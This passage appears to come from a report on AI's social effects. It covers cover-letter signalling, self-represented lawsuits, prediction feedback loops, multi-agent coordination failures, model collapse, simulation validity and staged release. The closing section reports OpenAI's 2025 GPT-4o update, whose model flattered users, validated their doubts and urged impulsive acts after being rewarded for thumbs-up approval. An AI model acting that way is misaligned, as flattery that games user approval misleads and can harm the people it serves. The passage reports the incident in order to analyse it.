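Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the same platform over a longer period to find out what employers had learned from the letters. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, and include records of what workers clicked and when.

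Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about each letter, scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood how difficult the task was. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English. The tailoring questions counted double, but a near-copy of another letter by the same worker got zero on all five. They then rescaled the total to 0–18. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a human reader's about as much as two human readers' scores differed from each other.

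The average letter scored 5.2 for tailoring before ChatGPT and 7.5 in the last months of the data. Letters from the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9. Employers came to care less about tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. By 2024, it raised them only as much as bidding $15 less.

The click records suggest why. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters, and those who won the job were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. In 2024, time spent still predicted five-star work, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letters. Among letters from the AI tool, those that took longer scored lower for tailoring. Tailoring also no longer predicted five-star work.

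Ratings exist only for workers who won a job. Someone who won one despite a poor letter probably had other strengths, so these figures may understate how informative letters used to be.

### What only a model can estimate

These results don't show whether employers now hire less able workers, because the platform doesn't record ability and much else changed after 2022. AI may have made some programmers more productive, or led employers to post different jobs. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a set of equations describing how people make decisions, fitted to data. It works in four steps.

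1. Each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Effort costs able workers less.
2. Employers estimate ability from the letter and from visible details such as reputation. They hire the applicant who seems the best value, or nobody.
3. The researchers use data from before ChatGPT to find the abilities and costs that would make workers' actual prices and effort sensible choices.
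4. They remove the information in the letters, let workers choose new prices, and let employers choose again.

Researchers need the third step because the same data can have different explanations. Suppose workers who write good letters also charge more. If they charge more only because employers will pay it, they will cut their prices when employers can no longer judge workers by their letters, and still win jobs. But if the work costs them more, perhaps because they have better offers elsewhere, they will lose jobs to cheaper workers. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more able workers tend to have higher costs, although the correlation is only 0.19.

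In the simulated market, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. For example, if the most able fifth had been getting 30 of every 100 jobs, they would now get about 24. Average wages fall by 5 per cent. Employers hardly lose overall, because they hire less able workers at lower wages.

| Finding | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
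| Employers give tailored letters less weight | Observed in their hiring choices |
| Tailoring no longer predicts five-star work | Observed, but only for workers who won jobs |
| Effort on letters costs able workers less | Assumed in the model |
| Abler workers have higher costs | Inferred from prices and effort |
| The ablest fifth win 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth 14% more | Simulated |

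The 19 per cent is therefore an estimate of what would happen if letters became worthless and nothing else changed, not a count of what happened on Freelancer.com. The real shift was probably smaller, because letters kept some of their value and the model does not include the option for employers to add tests or longer interviews.

The model lets employers fall back on reputation, but reputation and the other visible details explain only about 3 per cent of the estimated variation in ability, which is a reason to doubt that review scores made up for the loss. The steady number of filled jobs that Cui and colleagues found is not very reassuring either, because employers in the simulation fill 40.2 per cent of jobs instead of 40.9 per cent even though they hire noticeably different people. Filled jobs are easy to count, but a study that counted only these would miss almost all of this change.

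### Who gains most from AI

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) argues that making applications easier to write with AI can make them more or less informative, depending on who gains most from AI. Suppose an expert's pitch scores 7 without AI and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's pitch and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, and an employer will often confuse the two. If AI adds 3 points to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the gap grows to 5 and the expert is easier to recognise.

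They tested this in 2023 with 343 people who each had experience in one field. Each person wrote pitches for a job or a new business, in their own field and in one they didn't know, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing, estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field. ChatGPT increased their errors by 4 to 9 per cent on average. But it made the estimates more accurate when the writers came from countries where English is not the main language, because among these writers it helped experts more than novices. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that the experts knew the English terms of their own field, so they could get more out of ChatGPT.

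The evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with. Employers usually don't, so the errors in a real market could be larger or smaller.

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports two experiments that are closer to ordinary hiring. In one, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, scored the ChatGPT group's letters about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The weakest letters gained most, which by Cowgill's argument should make letters less informative.

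The higher marks did not clearly lead to more interviews. ChatGPT mainly improved the openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's motivation. But the sample was too small to rule out a benefit, and the results are compatible with anything from about a quarter lower odds of a better interview rating to more than double the odds. The students may also have had less to gain from AI because they had much more time than workers on Freelancer.com, who typically spent a minute or two on an application.

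### Detecting AI text

In their other experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed some of these letters to 401 recruiters, most of them in the United Kingdom. Recruiters who had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with were right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Those who were told gave higher marks to strong letters written without ChatGPT. Recruiters would therefore have used this information if they could have worked it out themselves.

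Researchers have the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues consider detection software unreliable, so they relied on the platform's record of who had clicked on its tool. That record misses anyone who pasted in a letter from ChatGPT, so some letters counted as unaided were written with AI. This makes letters with and without AI look more alike than they are.

Even fairly accurate software can mislead. Suppose applicants use AI for 20 per cent of letters, and a detector flags 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. It will flag 24 letters in every 100, and people will have written eight of those without help. Researchers who know both error rates can correct the total:

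true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The correction fails if the error rates change, which is likely as models improve. Suppose that a year later applicants use AI for 40 per cent of letters, but the detector catches only 35 per cent of them. It will flag 20 letters in every 100, so AI use will seem to have fallen even though it has doubled.

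### Courts with more self-represented plaintiffs

A lawyer's involvement in a lawsuit is also a signal that someone with legal training thought the case worth bringing. People in the United States can sue in federal court without a lawyer, and AI makes it easier for them to write documents that look professional. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) analysed records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those brought by prisoners. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives Shah and Levy's counts.

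| Year | New federal lawsuits by self-represented people |
|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | About 23,000 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |
| 2026, as of May | 29,323 |

These suits made up about 11 per cent of the total before ChatGPT and 16.8 per cent in 2025. If the share had stayed at 11 per cent and the number of other suits had been the same, there would have been about 25,400 such suits in 2025, 16,000 fewer than there were. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent, in about 2.8 million filings. Both studies analyse federal court filings, so their agreement is good evidence that the share rose, but not of what caused the rise.

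Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy can't prove that AI is responsible. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen, which could bring more people to court without lawyers. Filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession.

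That increase is far smaller than the recent one, which put the 2025 count about 80 per cent above the earlier average. Shah and Levy also found that the growth was concentrated in types of case that need formulaic documents and absent from more complex ones. This comparison resembles difference-in-differences, with the complex cases as the comparison group. It makes AI a likely cause of much of the rise, but debt disputes may also be formulaic, so economic hardship could produce some of the same pattern. Courts could get better evidence by asking a random sample of plaintiffs how they wrote their complaints.

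Much of the added work falls on people who may never have used AI. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* reports that each of these cases also involves more motions than before, which means more work for judges. *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* (2026), by a lawyer who worked for defendants in Minneapolis, describes how the other side had to deal with longer complaints and more motions, which looked increasingly professional but were still legally unsound. The lawyer also recognises that AI can help people without a lawyer get a hearing at all.

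A count of lawsuits doesn't show how many come from people with good claims they couldn't bring before and how many come from people with hopeless ones. Courts could learn more from the share of these suits that survive a motion to dismiss, the hours judges spend on them, and how much longer other litigants wait for a decision.

### More submissions without more results

Extra work can fall on job applicants too. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen employers on an online labour market were offered an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers spent 44 per cent less time writing and were 19 per cent more likely to post a job, but the number of matches with workers did not increase. The additional posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring. If 100 posts became 119 and each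 attracted 30 applications, workers would write 570 more applications without any additional hires.

The same could happen in peer review. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions a year and publishes 200, and reviewers spend ten hours on each submission. If AI raises submissions to 1,300 and the journal still publishes 200 papers, reviewers will work 13,000 hours instead of 10,000, usually without pay. Reviewing time per published paper will rise from 50 hours to 65, but the journal will know this only if it asks reviewers how long they spend. Otherwise, the editor might mistake the 30 per cent rise in submissions for success. Open-source software projects, where volunteers often check the code that others submit, could keep the same kind of record.

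## Simulating many users and the feedback between them

Researchers could count the additional lawsuits and job applications only after people had changed their behaviour. To look ahead, they can simulate a population of users who affect one another. This is especially useful for studying how similar advice may lead many people to act alike, and how a prediction may change the data that people later use to judge it. Tests of one user can't reveal either mechanism.

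A tip about an empty road saves a driver time unless every driver gets it. A bank that expects a customer to miss payments may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to miss them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the bank's problem a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Machine learning usually assumes that a model's settings, written θ, have no effect on the data. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result when people act on a model with settings θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

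PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model is about a case. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model.

These can be different models, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows. Suppose 70 per cent of a group of borrowers would miss a payment if the bank predicted a risk of 50 per cent. The bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so every 10 points it adds to its prediction raise the true rate by 2 points. The bank predicts 70 per cent and observes 74. It retrains the model, predicts 74 and observes 74.8, and settles at 75. The model is now stable and its predictions match the observed rate, yet 5 borrowers in every 100 miss a payment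 only because the bank predicted 75 per cent instead of 50.

The performatively optimal model is worse for these borrowers. It predicts that 83 per cent will miss a payment, and 77 per cent do. Its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because outcomes are easier to predict when more borrowers miss a payment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining leads to the highest performative risk instead of the lowest. Neither kind of model is necessarily good for the people it makes predictions about.

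Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. If a hospital's model predicts an illness early enough for the hospital to prevent it, the model will look inaccurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) discusses this problem.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the error measure has a suitable shape. They also assume that using the same model twice produces the same data. That is doubtful for a résumé ranker, because applicants may know more about which phrases rank well in the ranker's second year than in its first.

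### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, which then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods covered by a single officer. Each ball stands for a crime recorded in the neighbourhood of that colour. Every day the model draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, the model adds another ball of the same colour.

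Suppose the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Patrolling in proportion to crime would put the officer in B on about 52 per cent of days, but in the model the officer eventually spends all their time there. If the two rates are equal, the split depends on the initial records and early luck, and the model does not converge on equal patrols. Both results occur even though the officer records every discovery accurately. In the bank example the prediction changed people's behaviour, whereas here it changes only which crimes enter the data.

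Ensign and colleagues also used data from Oakland, California, building on an earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac. Police had recorded 609 incidents in one area and 379 in another. Estimates of drug use suggested that the first area should get 56.7 per cent of the patrols, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where officers go. If accurate reports and officers' discoveries had equal weight, the formula in the paper would give the first area about 60 per cent of the patrols.

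Their remedy is to ignore some of the crimes that officers discover. If officers spend 90 per cent of their days in A, the software ignores 90 per cent of the crimes they find there, and 10 per cent of those they find in B. If crime rates are equal and officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, the software counts 9 in each. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, this moved the predictions close to the right ratio, although they remained noisy. But the remedy assumes that discoveries and reports reflect true crime rates, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed.

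The direction of the bias also varies by city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore and found feedback loops in both predictive policing and hot spots policing, a simpler method that sends officers to areas with many past crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods.

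Evidence from real patrols is limited. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after years of feedback.

### Employers with similar models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that using different models does less than one would expect to keep employers from making identical mistakes. The study compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

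Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none.

All 20 employers were filling the same job, and some of those applicants were probably unsuited to it, so random ranking is a poor baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst changes the baseline. A comparison with 20 human recruiters would be more informative.

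Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can make worse decisions overall by sharing an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each would otherwise use. If separate recruiters make different mistakes, one may notice a good applicant whom the others missed.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of that model, the best possible total welfare is at most twice what employers achieve by each pursuing their own interest. They describe this as close to optimal, but up to half the possible welfare could still be lost, and the result doesn't show who would bear the loss.

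### Two roads and one warning

Similar models can also cause trouble when their users compete for space. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 AI agents choose between two identical roads every day for 60 rounds. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. When a share p of drivers takes one road, the mean travel time is:

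p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

The mean over many rounds is therefore 60 minutes plus 160 times the average squared distance from an even split. It is 60 minutes if the drivers always divide evenly and 100 if they all take the same road.

Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini. It saw its own recent trips, and the researchers instructed it to consider how others might react to the same information. They varied only the message that all the agents received each day.

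| Daily message | Mean travel time | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly all the agents changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes | The crowd moved back and forth, but less |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes | The agents divided almost evenly |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers might follow it | 95 minutes | About 96% stayed on the same road |

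Adding the warning therefore made the average driver's trip about half an hour longer. The predicted crowding never happened because the agents avoided the road named in the warning. They still avoided it when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

Any agent on the busy road could have saved time by switching alone. At a split of 47 to 3, drivers on the busy road take 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent who switched would be the fourth driver on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, a saving of 68.8 minutes. Few agents switched, and those that did usually returned to the busy road the next day. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning reduced the mean only to 86 minutes.

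It helped to warn only some of the agents. In groups of 20 where the other agents saw yesterday's times, the mean time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned and 95 with all warned. About 70 per cent of unwarned agents chose the quieter road, compared with about 4 per cent of warned agents, so a mixed group split more evenly between the roads.

People did not have this problem. The researchers recruited 240 people for 12 groups of 20 and paid them more for shorter trips. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes, while six saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8. Choosing by coin toss would also average about 62 minutes. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may be why the groups stayed balanced.

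Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups. Everyone received the tip and warning.

| Group of 20 | Mean for agents | Mean for people | Mean for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 66.5 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80.2 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

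People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, although they were poor at estimating how many agents were in their group. With 15 agents in the group, people did nearly as well as possible, since the trip takes 80 minutes on a road with 15 drivers and 40 minutes on the other road with five. If the agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have had the longer trips. The group average can hide this difference. With ten agents, the average was about the same as in the all-human groups, but the agents' trips took nine minutes longer than the people's.

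The warning made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash more likely to avoid the quieter road, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to the mean. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced the mean under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, with its default reasoning, became stuck choosing one road even without the warning and averaged about 92 minutes, because better reasoning about other drivers doesn't help if every agent reaches the same conclusion.

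The game is much simpler than real traffic, and the instruction to think about others may have encouraged avoidance. Ezaki and colleagues also didn't mix AI models in one group, so it is unclear whether a mixed group would balance traffic across the roads as people did.

### Idle servers and private numbers

Agents can also crowd towards an opportunity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave nine agents one job each and a last chance to finish it on one of two servers. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. A status report still listed the larger server as down, but all the agents saw a record of a job it had just completed.

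If m agents choose the larger server and b choose the smaller, they complete min(m, 6) + min(b, 2) jobs. Seven on the larger and two on the smaller would complete eight. When all nine choose the larger server, they complete six and the smaller server is idle. Each agent then has a two-in-three chance of success, but any one of them would have been certain to succeed by choosing the smaller server while the others stayed.

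All five models tested left capacity unused. Four sent nearly every job to the larger server and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many to the smaller server and completed 4.9. If each agent had chosen the larger server at random with 74 per cent probability, the agents would have completed 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers then gave each agent a random number without explaining what it was for. When the nine numbers differed, GPT-6.1 Sol's completions rose from 6.0 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, completions were 5.1 for Sol and 5.5 for Gemini, so the benefit came from the differences between agents. The numbers made little or no difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

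Crowding also does no harm if there is enough capacity or time. If only six jobs were left, or if the agents had another round to finish, they could all choose the larger server and lose nothing.

### A separate agent for each user

Groups can also fail when their agents have different information and goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. It compared a coordinator, one agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

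In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their work. In another, programmers needed to merge code changes before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients sought appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the last, groups arranged a shared meal or trip. The table shows how the two Claude models performed in three of these settings when team members could message each other.

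| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes, share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patients booked on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the shared meals and trips, one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator met these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

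The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16. With the meals and trips, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often had not read the message when it ordered. In the clinic, agents often offered patients a later day or a place on a waiting list, even when they had all the facts that made the case urgent.

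Each setting also needed its own remedy. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46 per cent from simply rerunning them. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 per cent, compared with the coordinator's 84 per cent, but the researchers gave those instructions only to the team. Separate agents therefore do not necessarily do worse.

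A coordinator would probably have solved the road and server problems too, by dividing the drivers among the roads and the jobs among the servers. But it would need everyone's information and the authority to disappoint some users, and strangers or competing companies may not give it either one. The study had no human teams, so it can't show whether people's own assistants would have coordinated better.

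### When useful AI makes shared information worse

Another shared resource is the text that developers use to train new models, which increasingly includes the output of older ones. Models trained on such output can become less varied and less accurate, a problem called model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines what happens if AI helps each user but gets worse as more people use it.

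In their model, people work in pairs. Each person can do half of a task by hand, use AI for it, or do nothing. A half done by hand is worth b/2 to each partner and costs the worker c_h in effort. A half done with AI is worth a/2 to each partner and costs the user only c_a. The quality of AI work falls as its use grows:

a = b − m × share of people using AI

The number m measures how severe the collapse is. In one of the paper's examples, b is 4.5, c_h is 2, c_a is 1.5 and m is 2. When everybody works by hand, each person gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort without losing quality, and gets 3. As others follow, AI gets worse. Switching stops when half the people use AI, because a user then loses as much in quality as she saves in effort. By then everyone gets only 2.25, and nobody can do better by switching back alone.

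This loss is unavoidable whenever some people keep working by hand while others use AI. For the mixture to last, both groups must do equally well, or people would keep switching. Those who work by hand are worse off than before AI because some of their partners now deliver poorer work, so those who use AI must be worse off by the same amount.

The result differs for other kinds of task. The table gives the average payoff before and after AI arrives, using the paper's values.

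| Would people do the task without AI? | Mild collapse (m = 0.4) | Severe collapse (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No (b = 3.5) | 0 → 1.6, for example transcription | 0 → 0.4, for example documenting code |
| Yes (b = 4.5) | 2.5 → 2.6, for example medical diagnosis | 2.5 → 2.25, for example journalism |

The title of the paper is therefore too broad, since welfare falls in only one of these four cases. It would also fall for tasks like diagnosis if the loss of quality exceeded the effort saved. The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

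- AI gets worse as more people use it, and developers don't prevent this by filtering their data or improving their methods.
- AI takes less effort than human work, and the results are never better.
- Partners share the benefit equally, so someone who delivers poorer work bears only half of the immediate loss.
- People all have the same costs and abilities, and they copy whoever is doing better.
- Welfare means the average payoff once behaviour has settled, which leaves out any gains along the way.

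The first assumption matters most, because AI never lowers welfare in this model if m is zero. The values in the table are illustrative, and Baumann and colleagues sort the real tasks by judgement rather than by measuring m. The second assumption is already false for some work. For example, Paliskara and colleagues mention that a large group of AI agents produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous open problem in mathematics. If AI remained better than people even when everybody used it, everybody would switch and benefit.

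Baumann and colleagues also consider habit. If people who use AI for transcription then use it for journalism too, the harm in journalism can outweigh the benefit in transcription. Someone who studied each use separately would miss this.

### When to trust a simulation

In the studies of roads, servers and teams, the simulated agents are AI systems that people might deploy, so they don't need to behave like humans. Other simulations use language models as stand-ins for people, and those simulations need to be compared with real groups. For example, the simulated patients in the medical trial described earlier did much better than the human participants.

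A simulation can match a group's average behaviour and still misrepresent the individuals in it. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used nine language models to repeat a large human experiment on cooperation. The closest match reproduced the early fall and later levelling off of cooperation. But on one network, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents (standard deviation 0.07) than among people (0.17). The agents also responded differently from people to their neighbours' choices. Similarly, a traffic simulation whose simulated drivers are too alike might predict jams that real drivers would avoid.

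Researchers should also vary the wording and the model. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues presented the same description of an agent's character in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the layout shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but the same change shifted it by only 1 point in another model. A researcher who tried one layout in one model could easily mistake an effect of formatting for a fact about cooperation. In the road experiment, one rewording of the warning left the agents just as stuck, and another reduced the mean to 83 minutes.

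Even a stable pattern can have several possible causes. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect. In the road experiment, this meant adding a single warning to an otherwise identical message.

The hardest test of a simulation is to predict what will happen in the field. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13,835 social media users and added news posts to their feeds. News's share of engagement rose by 6.6 percentage points in one version and 11.0 in the other. In an earlier field experiment on YouTube, the share of news people watched rose by 16.3 points. The studies added different amounts of news, but the effects for each additional point of news in the feed were similar, at 1.33 and 1.11 points in the two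 simulated versions and 1.36 on YouTube.

This is encouraging, but the YouTube result was already known and concerned watching videos rather than liking or sharing posts. The simulation's largest effect came from moving news to the top of the feed, and no comparable human study has tested that. That effect may be exaggerated, because language models read a feed as one long text and may favour whatever comes first. Li and colleagues recommend making the prediction before running the human experiment.

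| Study | Compared with people? | Changed the wording? | Several models? | Predicted a field result in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads | Yes, in the same game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two servers | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Worse Together* | No | Only to test remedies | Yes | No |
| News feeds | Yes, with an earlier field experiment | One fixed set-up | No | No |

None of these studies meets the last criterion, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how large an effect will be. *SocioVerse2* (2026) notes that "what if" simulations are especially hard to check, because the alternative never happened.

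Before its two-stage trial, the employment agency with an AI tool for job seekers could simulate towns at several saturations and record the share of job seekers using the tool at which it expects users to start crowding into the same vacancies. It could then run the trial with saturations on either side of that share. If the prediction failed, the agency would still have the trial results, and would know not to rely on the simulation for saturations it hadn't tested.

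## Deciding what to change and watching after release

An organisation usually has to decide whether to release an AI system before it has all the evidence it wants. *The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) calls this the dilemma of control. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time the effects are visible, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

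The rail operator faces this dilemma with its ranking tool. Before it signs a contract, it can drop the tool with one email, but it has no results from its own vacancies. Three years later it will have plenty of results, but it may have fewer screeners and nobody who remembers the old way of hiring. More research beforehand can't fully solve this because, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, many effects become evident only once people use a technology widely and build it into their institutions. Collingridge doubted that better prediction was the answer and preferred decisions that are easy to correct.

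### Staged release and advance commitments

Staged release is one way to keep a decision correctable. A system goes to a few people first, and to more only if the results are acceptable. The operator could start with one of its 20 regions and keep the old process in the others. A serious fault would then affect about a twentieth of the operator's applicants, and screeners elsewhere would still know how to work without the tool.

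A small release stage can miss a rare harm. If a chatbot update seriously harms 1 user in 100,000, a stage of 50,000 users has about a 61 per cent chance of including nobody it would harm, but a release to 500 million users would harm about 5,000. Small stages also can't reveal crowding that begins only when most people have a system. Some releases are hard to reverse at any size, because people keep the models they download. People also come to depend on the models they use, as the protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal showed.

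Staged release works best when the organisation writes down before the launch which results would make it stop and who will decide. Otherwise the people who championed the system will judge the results, and they can nearly always find a reason to delay stopping for another month. The operator could put its commitment in the contract by signing for one year instead of five and keeping the right to leave if the tool fails an agreed test.

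Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends that the people concerned work together early and continuously. The operator should therefore let applicants and controllers comment on the test before it signs.

### From a finding to a decision

Findings often end up in a report that nobody acts on. A simple procedure makes that less likely.

1. Name the harm and the people who bear it. "The ranker is biased" is too vague to act on, whereas "qualified applicants from outside the railways lose interviews" suggests both a measure and a remedy.
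2. Set a threshold and an owner. The owner is a named person who can suspend the tool without asking anyone's permission.
3. Choose what to change. The options are the model, the product around it, the workflow, who has access, and the surrounding institution.
4. Measure again in the same way, and check that the change hasn't hurt another group.

The table applies this to the rail operator, with illustrative thresholds.

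| Harm and who bears it | Threshold | Owner | First change | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants lose interviews | Blind readers would have shortlisted 10 of 200 low-ranked applicants | Head of recruitment | Workflow: screeners read every application | After ten more batches |
| One group of applicants does worse than equally qualified others | Its shortlisting rate is under 80% of theirs over six months | Equality officer | Model: the vendor corrects the criteria responsible | Before accepting the update, and three months later |
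| Screeners take the blame for rankings they didn't check | They open fewer than 90% of the applications they decide on | HR director | Product: the ranking stays hidden until the screener opens the application | After one month |
| Applicants suffer from misleading chatbot summaries | Staff find serious errors in 2 of 50 summaries | Head of recruitment | Access: no chatbot in hiring meetings | After 50 more summaries |
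| Passengers face longer disruptions | Finalists fail the simulated disruption twice as often as before the ranker | Head of operations | Institution: operations staff help set the hiring criteria | After 30 more finalists |

The threshold in the first row allows for ordinary disagreement between readers. The operator already holds a batch of rejections if blind readers would have shortlisted any of 20 low-ranked applicants. Ten batches provide 200 readings, enough to judge the tool itself. The number of applicants shortlisted in those readings would reach ten only about 3 times in 100 if readers would shortlist 2.5 per cent of low-ranked applicants, a rate the operator might tolerate, and more than nine times in ten if they would shortlist 7.5 per cent. A lower threshold would catch faults sooner but cause more needless suspensions. It is worth choosing when the harm is severe or permanent.

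Checks must also match how quickly a system can cause harm. A review every ten batches suits a tool that ranks a few hundred people a month, but the owner of a feature that can produce thousands of harmful images an hour needs an automatic alert and a way to switch the feature off the same night.

### Three companies that changed course

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes probably weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

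OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and no rule for weighing the testers' unease against good test results, so it launched the update. The staged release failed because it relied on users' approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery because people often like being flattered.

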